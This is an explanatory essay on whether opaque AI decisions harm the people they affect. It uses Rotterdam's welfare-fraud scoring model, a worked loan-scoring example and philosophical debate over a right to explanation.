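# Explainability of AI decisions, and whether opacity harms the people affected

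## What is an opaque AI decision, and what is the explainability crisis said to be?

Banks, welfare offices, employers and courts use computer models to help decide who gets a loan, who keeps a benefit, who gets an interview and who goes free before trial. Some of these models are short lists of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Others are produced by machine learning, in which a program fits a model to past examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Often the person affected by a decision cannot find out why it was made, and sometimes the official who made it cannot either. Explainability is a broad term for a system's capacity to be accounted for in terms people understand, and researchers disagree about what it covers. A system is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge needed to understand how it reached its output.

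Critics hold that opacity makes decisions unfair and leaves nobody accountable for them. Whether opacity also causes the harm people suffer from these decisions is a separate question, which is easier to consider with an actual decision as an example.

### One decision in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this model because the city gave the code and the finished model file to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which analyzed them and published its methodology.

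The data came first. The city had records of 12,707 past investigations, each with the label "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and the label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. For each person it had 315 inputs, among them age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' remarks on physical appearance. From these the developers fitted a gradient boosting machine, a model made of many small decision trees. Each tree puts a person through up to nine yes-or-no tests and ends in a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, each fitted to correct the errors left by the ones before it. If x stands for one person's inputs and f₁ to f₅₀₀ for the trees, the risk score is

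s(x) = g(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₅₀₀(x)),

where g rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1.

The city then ranked every recipient by score and treated the top tenth as high risk. On average, it picked about 1,000 people a year for investigation. An investigation could involve a check of bank statements or a home visit, and small errors could lead to cuts or large repayment demands. The city's director of income says that human consultants always made the final decision about benefits.

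One of the people it selected was Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61, whose case appears in the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). Reporters rebuilt the scoring system and let her enter her own details. An imaginary average recipient scored 0.3483. Ceelie's score rose to 0.4174 because she had no plan to find work, then fell to 0.3891 because she had lived in the same home for twenty years. Living outside central Rotterdam raised it above 0.4 again, and changing the sex from male to female raised it to 0.5123. Adding an adult son and a divorce brought it to 0.643, which counted as high risk. The investigators had asked her to explain €150 that her brother sent for her sixtieth birthday. They took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

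The people in this chain knew very different things. Accenture and the city's data staff were the developers. The city was the deployer, meaning it put the model to use. Investigators and consultants were the officials who acted on the score, and Ceelie was the affected person.

### Opaque to whom?

Many later writers on AI start from the definition of opacity in Humphreys's *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), a paper about scientific simulation. A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if the agent does not know all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible for the agent ever to know them all.

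For Humphreys, which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies the definition to machine learning and specifies that an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the output. His example is a bank's loan-risk model. The teller who enters the data needs to know that a date of birth goes in year first. The back-office employee who decides needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant needs to know which facts about her counted, and a regulator needs to know whether the model links a foreign birthplace with bad debt. Only the engineers need to know the variables inside the model. Zednik concludes that, for most of these people, making the system transparent means looking at the features of the world that its variables stand for.

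Taken literally, Humphreys's definition is very strict, since not knowing one relevant element of a process is enough to make it opaque. Ceelie learned from the reconstruction that her gender and her son had raised her score, but she had not followed the model's 500 trees, so by this definition the model stayed opaque to her, as it probably was to the people who built it. *Opacity thought through*, a later paper on simulations, treats opacity as a matter of degree. A method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its results arise, which fits cases like hers better. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tying opacity so closely to the person, arguing that some of it, especially in machine learning, does not come from anyone's limitations. Even so, opacity matters in a welfare office only when someone lacks the knowledge.

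The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) divides opacity into three types by source, and this is still the most useful division for analyzing a case.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. Courts in Wisconsin have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, while its maker kept the workings secret. Deployers usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published system or that rivals would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that both reasons can also hide self-serving behaviour by the decision-makers.

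Missing expertise makes a decision opaque when the model has been disclosed but the reader cannot use it. Rotterdam's model is a file that runs in R, a programming language for statistics. If the city had sent it to every recipient, most could have done nothing with it.

A model can be too complex for even experts to follow. Five hundred trees with up to nine tests each contain up to 4,500 tests, and no input has a fixed weight, because the effect of one answer depends on the other answers along the same path.

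Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, distinguishes nearly the same three kinds of opacity and offers a remedy for each. A court order can deal with secrecy and an expert witness with missing expertise, so neither problem is new to the law. Only systems that are opaque by nature may need new kinds of explanation, or an acceptance that a machine should not make some decisions. The Rotterdam case suggests that even complexity can be partly overcome. To find out how gender affected the scores, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, scored both and compared the results. The reporters didn't have to follow the model's decision trees, but they did need the model itself, which took most of two years to get.

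Opacity can be a problem with simple algorithms as well as very advanced AI. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, says citizens worry that government cannot explain how it reached a decision, and that this worry applies to simple algorithms as much as to technically complicated ones.

### Who has to answer for it

A person who learns how a score was produced has not yet made anyone answer for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability more narrowly than the good behaviour the word often loosely refers to. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences"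 to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is merely giving out information.

On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. An account also does not have to go to everyone. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* describes disclosure in stages, in part, through an intermediary or to selected audiences, and argues that much less secrecy can be justified when these options exist.

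In Rotterdam the actor was the city, since a model cannot owe anyone an explanation or bear a consequence. The main forum was the Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's own auditor. It found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, that some of the data risked biased results, and that the city had never checked whether its algorithms did better than the human methods they replaced. The city suspended the model in 2021. According to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, it later put a first version of an algorithm register on its website. This made the city accountable for the model, but a recipient who wanted an explanation of her own case had to ask for her file and wait.

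### Two complaints under one name

Kahn wrote in *What's Wrong with "Explainable A.I."* (Fortune, March 2022) that there was an explainability crisis, but probably not the one readers had in mind.

The explainability crisis is said to be that nobody can explain exactly why a deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers, made a particular prediction. Kahn mentions a commercial effect, that businesses think twice about using AI in health care, finance and government. Others focus on harm to people. Jessica Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in Brookings' *Explainability Won't Save AI* that opacity is especially troubling in health care, lending and criminal justice, "where significant harms have already been reported". That sentence doesn't show that opacity caused the harms. In her example from England, a simple algorithm set students' grades partly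 by their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools, and the students protested once they learned of it. The rule was unfair, but it was not hard to understand. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* makes a narrower claim, that when a biased algorithm is part of a system making millions of decisions a day, ordinary ways of contesting them are "largely illusory". This claim is about correcting errors, and it depends on speed and volume as much as on opacity.

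For Kahn, the crisis is that most of the explanations sold in response to worries about black boxes are faulty. Companies sell post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Kahn that "most of today's explainable A.I. is nonsense" and that many radiologists had come to him for help with explanations that made no sense. Kahn also draws on a paper in *Lancet Digital Health* by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, who call the hope of building trust through current methods false because the explanations are unreliable for individual decisions. For instance, a heat map laid over a lung scan marks a region without showing what in the region mattered. Doctors tend to assume that the software's output was based on whatever they would have looked at, so they may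 miss its errors.

Here the doctor is misled, and the patient is the person affected. This could plausibly harm patients, but Kahn names none who were harmed this way, and Lipton's remark is an expert's opinion given to a reporter, not a measurement. The two complaints also call for different remedies. More explanation should help if the problem is that models go unexplained, but if the explanations are unreliable, more of them could leave people worse off than none, since a doctor who has an explanation has less reason to keep looking. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam want doctors to rely on rigorous testing of how well a system performs, much as doctors prescribe acetaminophen without fully understanding how it works.

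### Opacity's share of a harm

Neither complaint settles whether opacity harmed anyone in particular. Chesterman's list of problems with black-box decisions comes close to a way of finding out: they may be worse because nobody can scrutinise and improve them, they may give cover to impermissible decisions, and some lose their legitimacy when the process is hidden. A decision can lack legitimacy even when its outcome was right, so that problem belongs to the moral argument. To trace causes, we can ask three questions about a case.

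Opacity can produce a wrong decision, hide it, or block its correction, and one case can involve more than one of these. Opacity produces a wrong decision if someone in the chain would have acted differently with knowledge they lacked, such as an official who would have thrown out a score on seeing what drove it. Amazon's résumé-screening algorithm, one of Chesterman's examples, shows how this can be avoided. It had learned from ten years of data to mark down women's applications, and the company shut it down when programmers discovered this. Opacity hides a wrong decision if the affected person or an overseer never knows there is anything to challenge. It blocks correction if someone knows the decision was wrong but lacks the means to prove it.

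For each yes, the next question is whether the harm would still have occurred if the relevant people had understood the same model, data and rules. Imagining a world with no algorithm would instead test whether the algorithm itself caused the harm. Ceelie's history is relevant to both comparisons. Rotterdam's fraud team had already investigated her in 2015, before the model existed, and had found nothing then either. So the city could put an innocent woman through an investigation without any algorithm, and even while the model was in use, staff still chose most of the people investigated, by themes such as single men in a certain neighbourhood.

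Removing only the opacity would not have changed her 2021 score of 0.643, but the city might have stopped using the model by then. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. The model's code included a script to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among the high scores, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The model's complexity did not prevent officials from knowing either fact, but the public could not see them. If a council or a court had seen them, it might have stopped the model sooner. This possible effect of secrecy does not show that opacity caused the investigation.

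Amsterdam's pilot system, Smart Check, offers a rough comparison. It turned municipal records on addresses, family, income, assets and past claims into a risk score and marked high-scoring applications for further inquiry, as the Max Planck Society's *Automatically Disadvantaged* describes. The city tested the model for bias, found some and revised it. It scrapped the system after finding that some bias remained in the live pilot, including against women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025).

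### Harms that stay hidden

If opacity hides wrong decisions, the worst cases may be ones nobody has written up, so a short list of proven harms is weak evidence that harm is rare. Lighthouse Reports approached dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam gave it this much access. Even Rotterdam disclosed the training data by accident, in the code of a web page of charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

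This does not mean that the missing cases are full of harm. The known cases are not a fair sample, because reporters and litigants look where they already suspect trouble. Leaks and records requests also uncover what was secret, so the cases found through them will tend to involve secrecy, whether or not it is common among the rest. Even good access may not show who was wronged. Lighthouse Reports could establish that the model gave women higher scores than men, but it had no data on how often investigators actually found fraud among women and men, so it could not compare the scores with those rates.

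Opacity can also make a decision by officials look like an algorithm's. In 2018, the city of Rotterdam investigated Oran, a resident who asked the Pulitzer Center's reporters not to use his real name, over a loan from a relative. He fought the city in court until June 2021, when he cleared his name and got €6,000 back. He never learned from the proceedings why the city had picked him, so he asked for his file. It recorded that the algorithm had not selected him, even though his risk score was in the top 15 percent. Officials had picked him during a check of single men.

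## What do people mean by explainability?

Oran's file recorded that a check of single men had set off his investigation. Some people would accept that as an explanation, but others would say the city still had to justify investigating someone for being a single man. Arguments about AI often mix up these two demands and several others, because writers use "explainability" to mean a property of a model, a statement about its output, a record of what a computer did, or the reasons behind a decision. An invented loan application helps show the differences.

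### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their yearly income in thousands, their debt ratio (the share of income that goes on repaying debts) and the number of missed payments on their record. The score is

z = −1 + 0.05 × income − 4 × debt ratio − 1.5 × missed payments,

and the lender turns it into an estimated chance of repayment with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Statisticians call this kind of model a logistic regression. The second formula converts any score into a chance between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 becomes 0.5. The lender approves anyone with a chance of at least 0.5, which means anyone with a score of at least 0.

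One applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.2 and one recorded missed payment. Her score is −1 + 2 − 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.3, so her estimated chance of repaying is 0.21, and the lender refuses her.

### Models that a person can follow

For many computer scientists, an explainable model is one whose workings a person can follow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this transparency and finds that people use the word for at least three properties. *Simulatability* means that a person given the inputs and the model's numbers could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, number and step has a plain meaning of its own. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For some methods, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution.

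The scorecard does well on all of these. The applicant could do the sum by hand, each weight is the number of points she gains or loses for something she recognises, and the mathematics of training such linear models is well understood. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, also uses logistic regression and, Lipton notes, gives interpretability as a reason.

Other models can have some of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too long for anyone to work through, and a small neural network may be easier to follow than a deep decision tree. Even a weight that looks obvious can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The scorecard's −4 for debt ratio likewise depends on which other inputs the lender chose to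 include.

Some writers reserve the word "interpretable" for models of this kind. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for example, wants designers to use them for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) defines interpretable models as simple and usually additive ones, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees, and contrasts them with "explainable" models, whose explanations are produced afterwards. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, but adds that an interpretable model only has to make sense to someone who knows machine learning. By that definition, a bank can call its logistic regression scorecard interpretable even if most of its customers wouldn't understand it.

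### Accounts given afterwards

One kind of post-hoc explanation is a counterfactual. The lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been 66 and everything else had stayed the same. Her debt ratio and missed payment lower her score by 2.3 points and the constant lowers it by another 1, so her income has to add 3.3 points. Each unit of income adds 0.05 points, so she needs an income of 3.3 / 0.05 = 66.

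The lender could also send a feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to the decision. This requires comparing her with another applicant, such as an average one. An average applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 0.25 and 0.2 missed payments scores 0.2, and the differences are as follows.

| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
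| Income | 40 | 50 | 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.2 | 0.25 | −4 × (0.2 − 0.25) = +0.2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −1.5 × (1 − 0.2) = −1.2 |

The effects add up to −1.5, which is the difference between her −1.3 and the average applicant's 0.2. Both explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what produced the output, and anyone can check them against the formula.

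Nobody can do this by hand for a large neural network, so developers estimate explanations with software such as LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to how the complex one behaves near a single case. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) think such simplified models are useful for teaching trained professionals what a system will probably do and how it might break. They distinguish these models from explanations as philosophers and sociologists understand the word.

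Some post-hoc explanations have an even looser connection to the model. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. Its explanations could sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions. Babic and Cohen call explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they produce explanations after the fact that may not match the actual reasons for the output.

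In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli broadly supports researchers' choice to put intelligible explanations ahead of complete or even realistic ones, which they have had to do because deep networks are so hard to understand. This approach seems right for someone who wants a rough idea of how a system behaves, but it is harder to defend for a loan applicant, who may spend a year acting on the lender's explanation.

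People also explain their decisions after the fact. Lipton points out that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. A loan officer who says "I wasn't sure about your income" is giving a post-hoc explanation, and nobody can check it against a formula.

### One decision or the whole system

The counterfactual and the attribution each explain a single refusal, so computer scientists call them local explanations. The scorecard's formula is a global explanation because it covers every applicant. Each kind can mislead someone who needs the other. Górski imagines a model that gives income half the weight across all cases, but in one case credit history decides the result. If that applicant knew only the overall weights, she might blame her income.

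A local explanation is equally weak evidence about the system. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that being able to trace one input to one output does not make a whole model transparent. A very complicated program may have a single easy path, such as an input that immediately produces an error message. Similarly, a regulator who saw only one applicant's attribution could not tell how the lender treats applicants with different debts and incomes, let alone whether it turns down one group more often than another.

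### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel, a philosopher, distinguishes three things that skilled users can know about a computation when nothing is kept secret from them. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others.

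The examples come mostly from science. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software by running the same model in two packages and comparing the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and someone who knew only the algorithm and the code would have trouble detecting the flipped bits.

For the lender, functional transparency means knowing the formula. Structural transparency would show whether a programmer had typed 15 instead of 1.5. Run transparency means knowing that the program received the numbers 40, 0.2 and 1 on the day of the application.

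The 1 was a mistake, because the missed payment in the applicant's file belongs to another person with the same name. With a 0 instead, her score is −1 + 2 − 0.8 = 0.2, her chance of repaying is 0.55, and the lender approves the loan.

The decision was wrong by the lender's own rule because the model received a false number. Even so, the model was transparent, and both explanations faithfully described what it did with that number.

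Creel makes a similar point about the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. Many of these scores count prior arrests, and if police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same crimes, the scores will reflect that bias. Finding this problem requires knowing how people collected the data and how the software uses it, not just reading the algorithm or the code.

The explanations still differ in how much they would help the applicant. The counterfactual about income would lead her to look for a better-paid job. The lender could just as truthfully have told her that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, and then she would probably have noticed the mistake. The formula does not determine which counterfactual the lender sends. The attribution would also have helped, because it lists the missed payment first and she knows she never missed one.

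Lipton suggests that explanations for people who want to contest a decision should rest on falsifiable claims and offer a way to challenge them. "Our records show one missed payment" is such a claim. But to prove it false, the applicant needs access to the evidence, in this case the record and the date of birth or address attached to it. Complexity played no part in her refusal. A badly chosen explanation could have hidden the mistake, and secrecy about the record could have prevented her from correcting it.

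### Causes and justifications

According to Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, someone who asks why they were refused a loan usually wants a justification as well as a causal explanation, meaning reasons that would make the decision right. Suppose the applicant's file records a missed payment that was actually missed by a namesake. Even after the mistake is discovered, the record and the lender's formula still explain the applicant's score of −1.3. But they don't justify the refusal, because that would require the applicant to have missed the payment.

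Justifying a decision also requires justifying the rule behind it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two problems with machine-learning models that other writers had treated as one. A model is *inscrutable* if people cannot understand it even when they can inspect it. It is *nonintuitive* if people can understand the rule but cannot see why it should hold. Describing the rules addresses inscrutability, but addressing nonintuitiveness requires explaining why the rules are what they are.

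A lender's scorecard that subtracts points for missed payments is easy to follow, and most people find it reasonable for a lender to worry about them. If the lender also subtracted a point from anyone who filled in the form in capital letters, because such applicants had defaulted more often in the past, the sum would be no harder. But an applicant who could follow every step would have no idea whether the penalty was fair. Selbst and Barocas argue that when a rule is described to people, they normally judge it by intuition, without noticing. This works when the rule is obviously good or obviously bad, but it fails for the strange but real patterns that make machine learning valuable.

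Even an intelligible pattern that holds in the data can be a bad reason to act. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn from asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

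Zednik matches each role around a bank's loan system with the knowledge it requires and with types of questions. The question types come from David Marr's work on explanation in cognitive science. What-questions are about which outputs follow from which inputs, and the teller who enters the data needs them answered. Why-questions are about what pattern in the world the system has picked up. Zednik thinks applicants, regulators and the employees who decide mostly ask why-questions, while engineers also need to know how the system works inside.

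He illustrates the difference with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It classified the pictures correctly, but by the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed on sunny days. An answer to Zednik's why-question would reveal the network's reliance on the weather. Such an answer would still not justify a decision. A lender might find that people born abroad really had defaulted more often and still have no right to use that fact.

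Górski argues that lenders should give consumers justifications, and regards technical explanations on their own as a "regulatory fiction". Górski compares lenders to judges. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and argue from them to the result, not to describe the neurons that fired or the mood that influenced the ruling. If an expert witness was involved, the judge cannot simply report that the expert decided. Similarly, Górski holds that a bank cannot just point to a credit score. It has to give the facts of the case, the relevant terms of law and contract, and an argument that connects them, but it need not disclose the model's inner workings.

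This would have suited the applicant, because a statement of the facts would have included the missed payment. But a lender could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what decided the case. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that people attributed to virtues such as leadership and originality, an explanation that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Górski suggests that language models could help write the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models sometimes invent facts. Those rules would also need to ensure that the stated reasons match the real causes. Otherwise a consumer could successfully dispute the stated reason and still not know what had counted against her.

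### An institution's account of itself

Explainability can also refer to how an organisation builds and runs a system. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A process-based explanation covers the governance of the system from design to use, while an outcome-based explanation covers what happened in a particular decision. The ICO's main aim for both, according to *What goes into an explanation?*, is to justify a result to the person it affects. The ICO put the guidance under review after a new data law in June 2025.

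Selbst and Barocas also look outside the model. They want developers to document how they made it, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. When people cannot tell by intuition whether a rule is reasonable, they can at least use this record to check whether the developers took care.

For the lender, an account of this kind would cover who chose the three inputs, how staff tested the formula and how the company matches payment records to applicants. If it matches them by name alone, an auditor could see that mix-ups were likely without looking at the formula, but would not learn whether one had happened to this applicant.

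### Is the word too vague to be useful?

Because explainability has so many meanings, one response is to stop treating it as the problem. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without one, nobody can say whether a technical feature, such as a short list of rules, makes an algorithm interpretable. Defining an interpretable system as an understandable one does not help, because it leaves open what "understandable" means and whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the workings behind it or its justification.

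Krishnan emphasizes the last of these. In a summary of her paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her as saying that the path an input takes through a neural network "does not straightforwardly map on to justificatory considerations". Similarly, someone who asks a person for the reason behind an answer is not asking for a description of neurons.

Her other argument would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or an absence of discrimination, and there may be ways to get these without interpreting an algorithm. Calling the lack of interpretability "the problem" confuses the problem with one possible solution and discourages people from looking for other solutions. The loan applicant, for example, needed a correct decision, and the lender could have given her one by comparing dates of birth before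 attaching a payment record to her file.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reply in *What is Interpretability?* that other solutions may well exist, but that this is no reason to give up on definitions, especially when people keep confusing the terms. They separate explaining from understanding. On one classic account in the philosophy of science, explaining an event means deducing it from the facts and a law or law-like statement. The scorecard's formula and the applicant's three numbers explain her score in roughly this way. If the formula had a million terms, nobody could follow the deduction, but it would still be a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity never makes a system less explainable, only harder to understand. They use *interpretation* to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

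By this definition, Rotterdam's 500 decision trees fully explained Ceelie's risk score, and the city could have said so even if she understood the score no better than before. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction rather stipulative. If explainability were that easy to achieve, computer scientists would not be working so hard on it. Those researchers are also usually trying to understand a model, not to simplify an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as the same and define both in terms of understanding, even if no single account covers every case. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also starts from understanding, arguing that methods of explanation lack a clear goal until someone says what it means to understand a model or a decision.

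Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's second argument too quick, because understanding a model may be valuable in itself, or useful for so many purposes that it deserves attention of its own, as money does. The comparison suits developers, who can use the same understanding to find bugs, test for bias and predict failures, but it is less convincing for affected people, whose purposes are narrower. For example, the loan applicant could have understood the scorecard perfectly and still been refused.

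Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the words. The replies show that people can give them definite meanings, but not that all the definitions refer to the same problem. Lipton more modestly advises anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to say which definition they mean, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

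### How the meanings slide

This confusion can lend support to the claim that there is an explainability crisis. For example, someone might argue that nobody can explain how large neural networks reach their outputs, that institutions make harmful decisions about people without explaining them, and that people are therefore suffering because AI cannot be explained.

Both premises may be true, but they use "explain" differently. The first uses it to mean following how a model works, while the second uses it to mean telling the affected person what happened and why the decision was right. If the lender had sent the applicant a one-line refusal, her case would have been a clear example for the second premise, even though she could work out the model by hand.

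Cases from the previous section could be misread in the same way. The English students lacked a good justification for their grades, Rotterdam's welfare recipients faced secrecy as well as complexity, and no algorithm had picked Oran. If all of these are counted together as unexplained decisions, they look like strong evidence that complex AI harms people. If they are sorted by what each person lacked, they support several smaller claims.

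Selbst and Barocas found writers using "secret", "opaque" and "black box" interchangeably, and often treating opacity as another word for secrecy. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes the common complaint that researchers barely agree on what transparency, interpretability and explainability mean. He also writes that opacity makes systems hard to check for accuracy and fairness, makes them less trustworthy and makes it harder for people to seek recourse, meaning a way to get a different decision. Each of these harms may be real, but evidence for one does not automatically support the others. A bank can measure accuracy without understanding the model, by comparing predictions with what borrowers later did. But an applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation of her own case.

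Babic and Cohen describe a similar shift in what explainability means when it is proposed as a remedy. Lawmakers ask for the reasons behind a decision, as in a Canadian bill that called for "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Developers then offer post-hoc explanations, which may not contain those reasons, and both groups call the result explainable AI. Babic and Cohen would prefer an open debate about whether to use simpler models even though some will be less accurate.

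Companies can also exploit the ambiguity. The lender could truthfully advertise a fully transparent model and a faithful explanation with every refusal, and a customer might reasonably assume that someone had checked the payment records.

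## Does an unexplained decision wrong the person it affects?

Suppose the lender had checked its payment records and the applicant really had missed a payment. The refusal would then have been correct under the lender's own rule. Several philosophers would say that the lender still wronged her if it sent a one-line refusal without giving a reason.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sorts the arguments for explainability into two groups. Outcome-based arguments object to opacity when it leads to worse decisions. Procedural arguments hold that a decision-maker owes people things such as a hearing or a reason, even if providing them would not change the decision. Most philosophers who call for explanations argue procedurally. The philosopher Alex London defends opaque tools in medicine by appealing to their accuracy, but accuracy alone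 does not answer a procedural argument. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether medical AI has to be explainable and no trend towards one.

### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from Josef K., the main character of Kafka's *The Trial*. Officials arrest and finally execute him, and nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court, so he could not have followed those rules and cannot show that the court has made a mistake.

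Vredenburgh calls what K. lacks *informed self-advocacy*. It consists of being able to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, to plan one's conduct around the rules, and to get mistakes or unfairness put right. The last of these is close to contestability, a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a right to something if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a threat, if nothing else protects that interest as well, and if the cost is tolerable.
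2. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within any hierarchical institution that they cannot avoid and that affects their prospects. Such an institution is fair and legitimate only if they can follow its rules and correct its mistakes.
3. Opacity threatens this interest, whether an algorithm or an ordinary bureaucracy is responsible for it.
4. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do, at a tolerable cost.

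It follows that these institutions owe people explanations. The argument doesn't assume that the institution decided anyone's case badly, so the wrong is keeping people uninformed. But being uninformed matters here because of what it stops people from doing.

Vredenburgh's right to explanation would have institutions help people plan by giving them the rules and some general facts about causes, such as what kinds of behaviour tend to lead to repaying a loan. To help people contest decisions and influence rules, institutions would also give a justification, meaning the main reasons for the rules or for applying them as the institution did. She does not ask for the causal history of each decision. At most, her right requires what Creel calls functional transparency, which an institution can often provide without anyone understanding the code.

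Vredenburgh argues that even an explanation this general can expose a mistake in one person's case. Her example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. Once campaigners had publicised its general method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own cases. That worked because the method was faulty. But the lender's rule was sound, so knowing it would not have helped the applicant with a namesake. She needed the second kind of explanation, a justification for applying the rule to her.

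A critic might say that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. According to Vredenburgh, most people with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would not have known they had grounds to complain. This supports her argument for a right to explanation, but it also suggests that such people need a lawyer at least as much as an explanation. She partly accepts this, because her version of the right includes free experts and advocates, much like the caseworkers who help people deal with welfare offices.

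### Superfluous, unobtainable or second best

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no right to most kinds of explanation for most decisions. They consider explanations of single bureaucratic decisions and of whole automated decision-making systems, and argue that a right to them would be superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

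In the loan example, applicants might not need an explanation if the lender showed every applicant its records, and might not be able to get one if the lender used a huge neural network. Checking dates of birth would be better than explaining decisions, because it would also protect applicants who never complain.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor concentrates on the second problem. She argues that a satisfactory explanation must identify factors that made a difference to the decision, in a form that suits the purpose of the person asking. Someone checking for fairness, for example, needs to know how the system applies its criteria across a population, while someone planning a new mortgage application needs to know what to change. Taylor thinks such explanations are difficult, if not impossible, to get from many automated systems, especially when people want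 reasons. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

Vredenburgh can partly reply that people chose a system's purpose and many of its rules, and can state their reasons. However, the rules for a complex model's learned patterns may have to come from a simplified copy, and she admits that a misleading copy could give people an illusion of understanding. Where a decision could seriously harm someone or take away an entitlement, she would rule out procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. For benefits such as jobs, she would accept vaguer explanations as long as the competitors were equally well informed.

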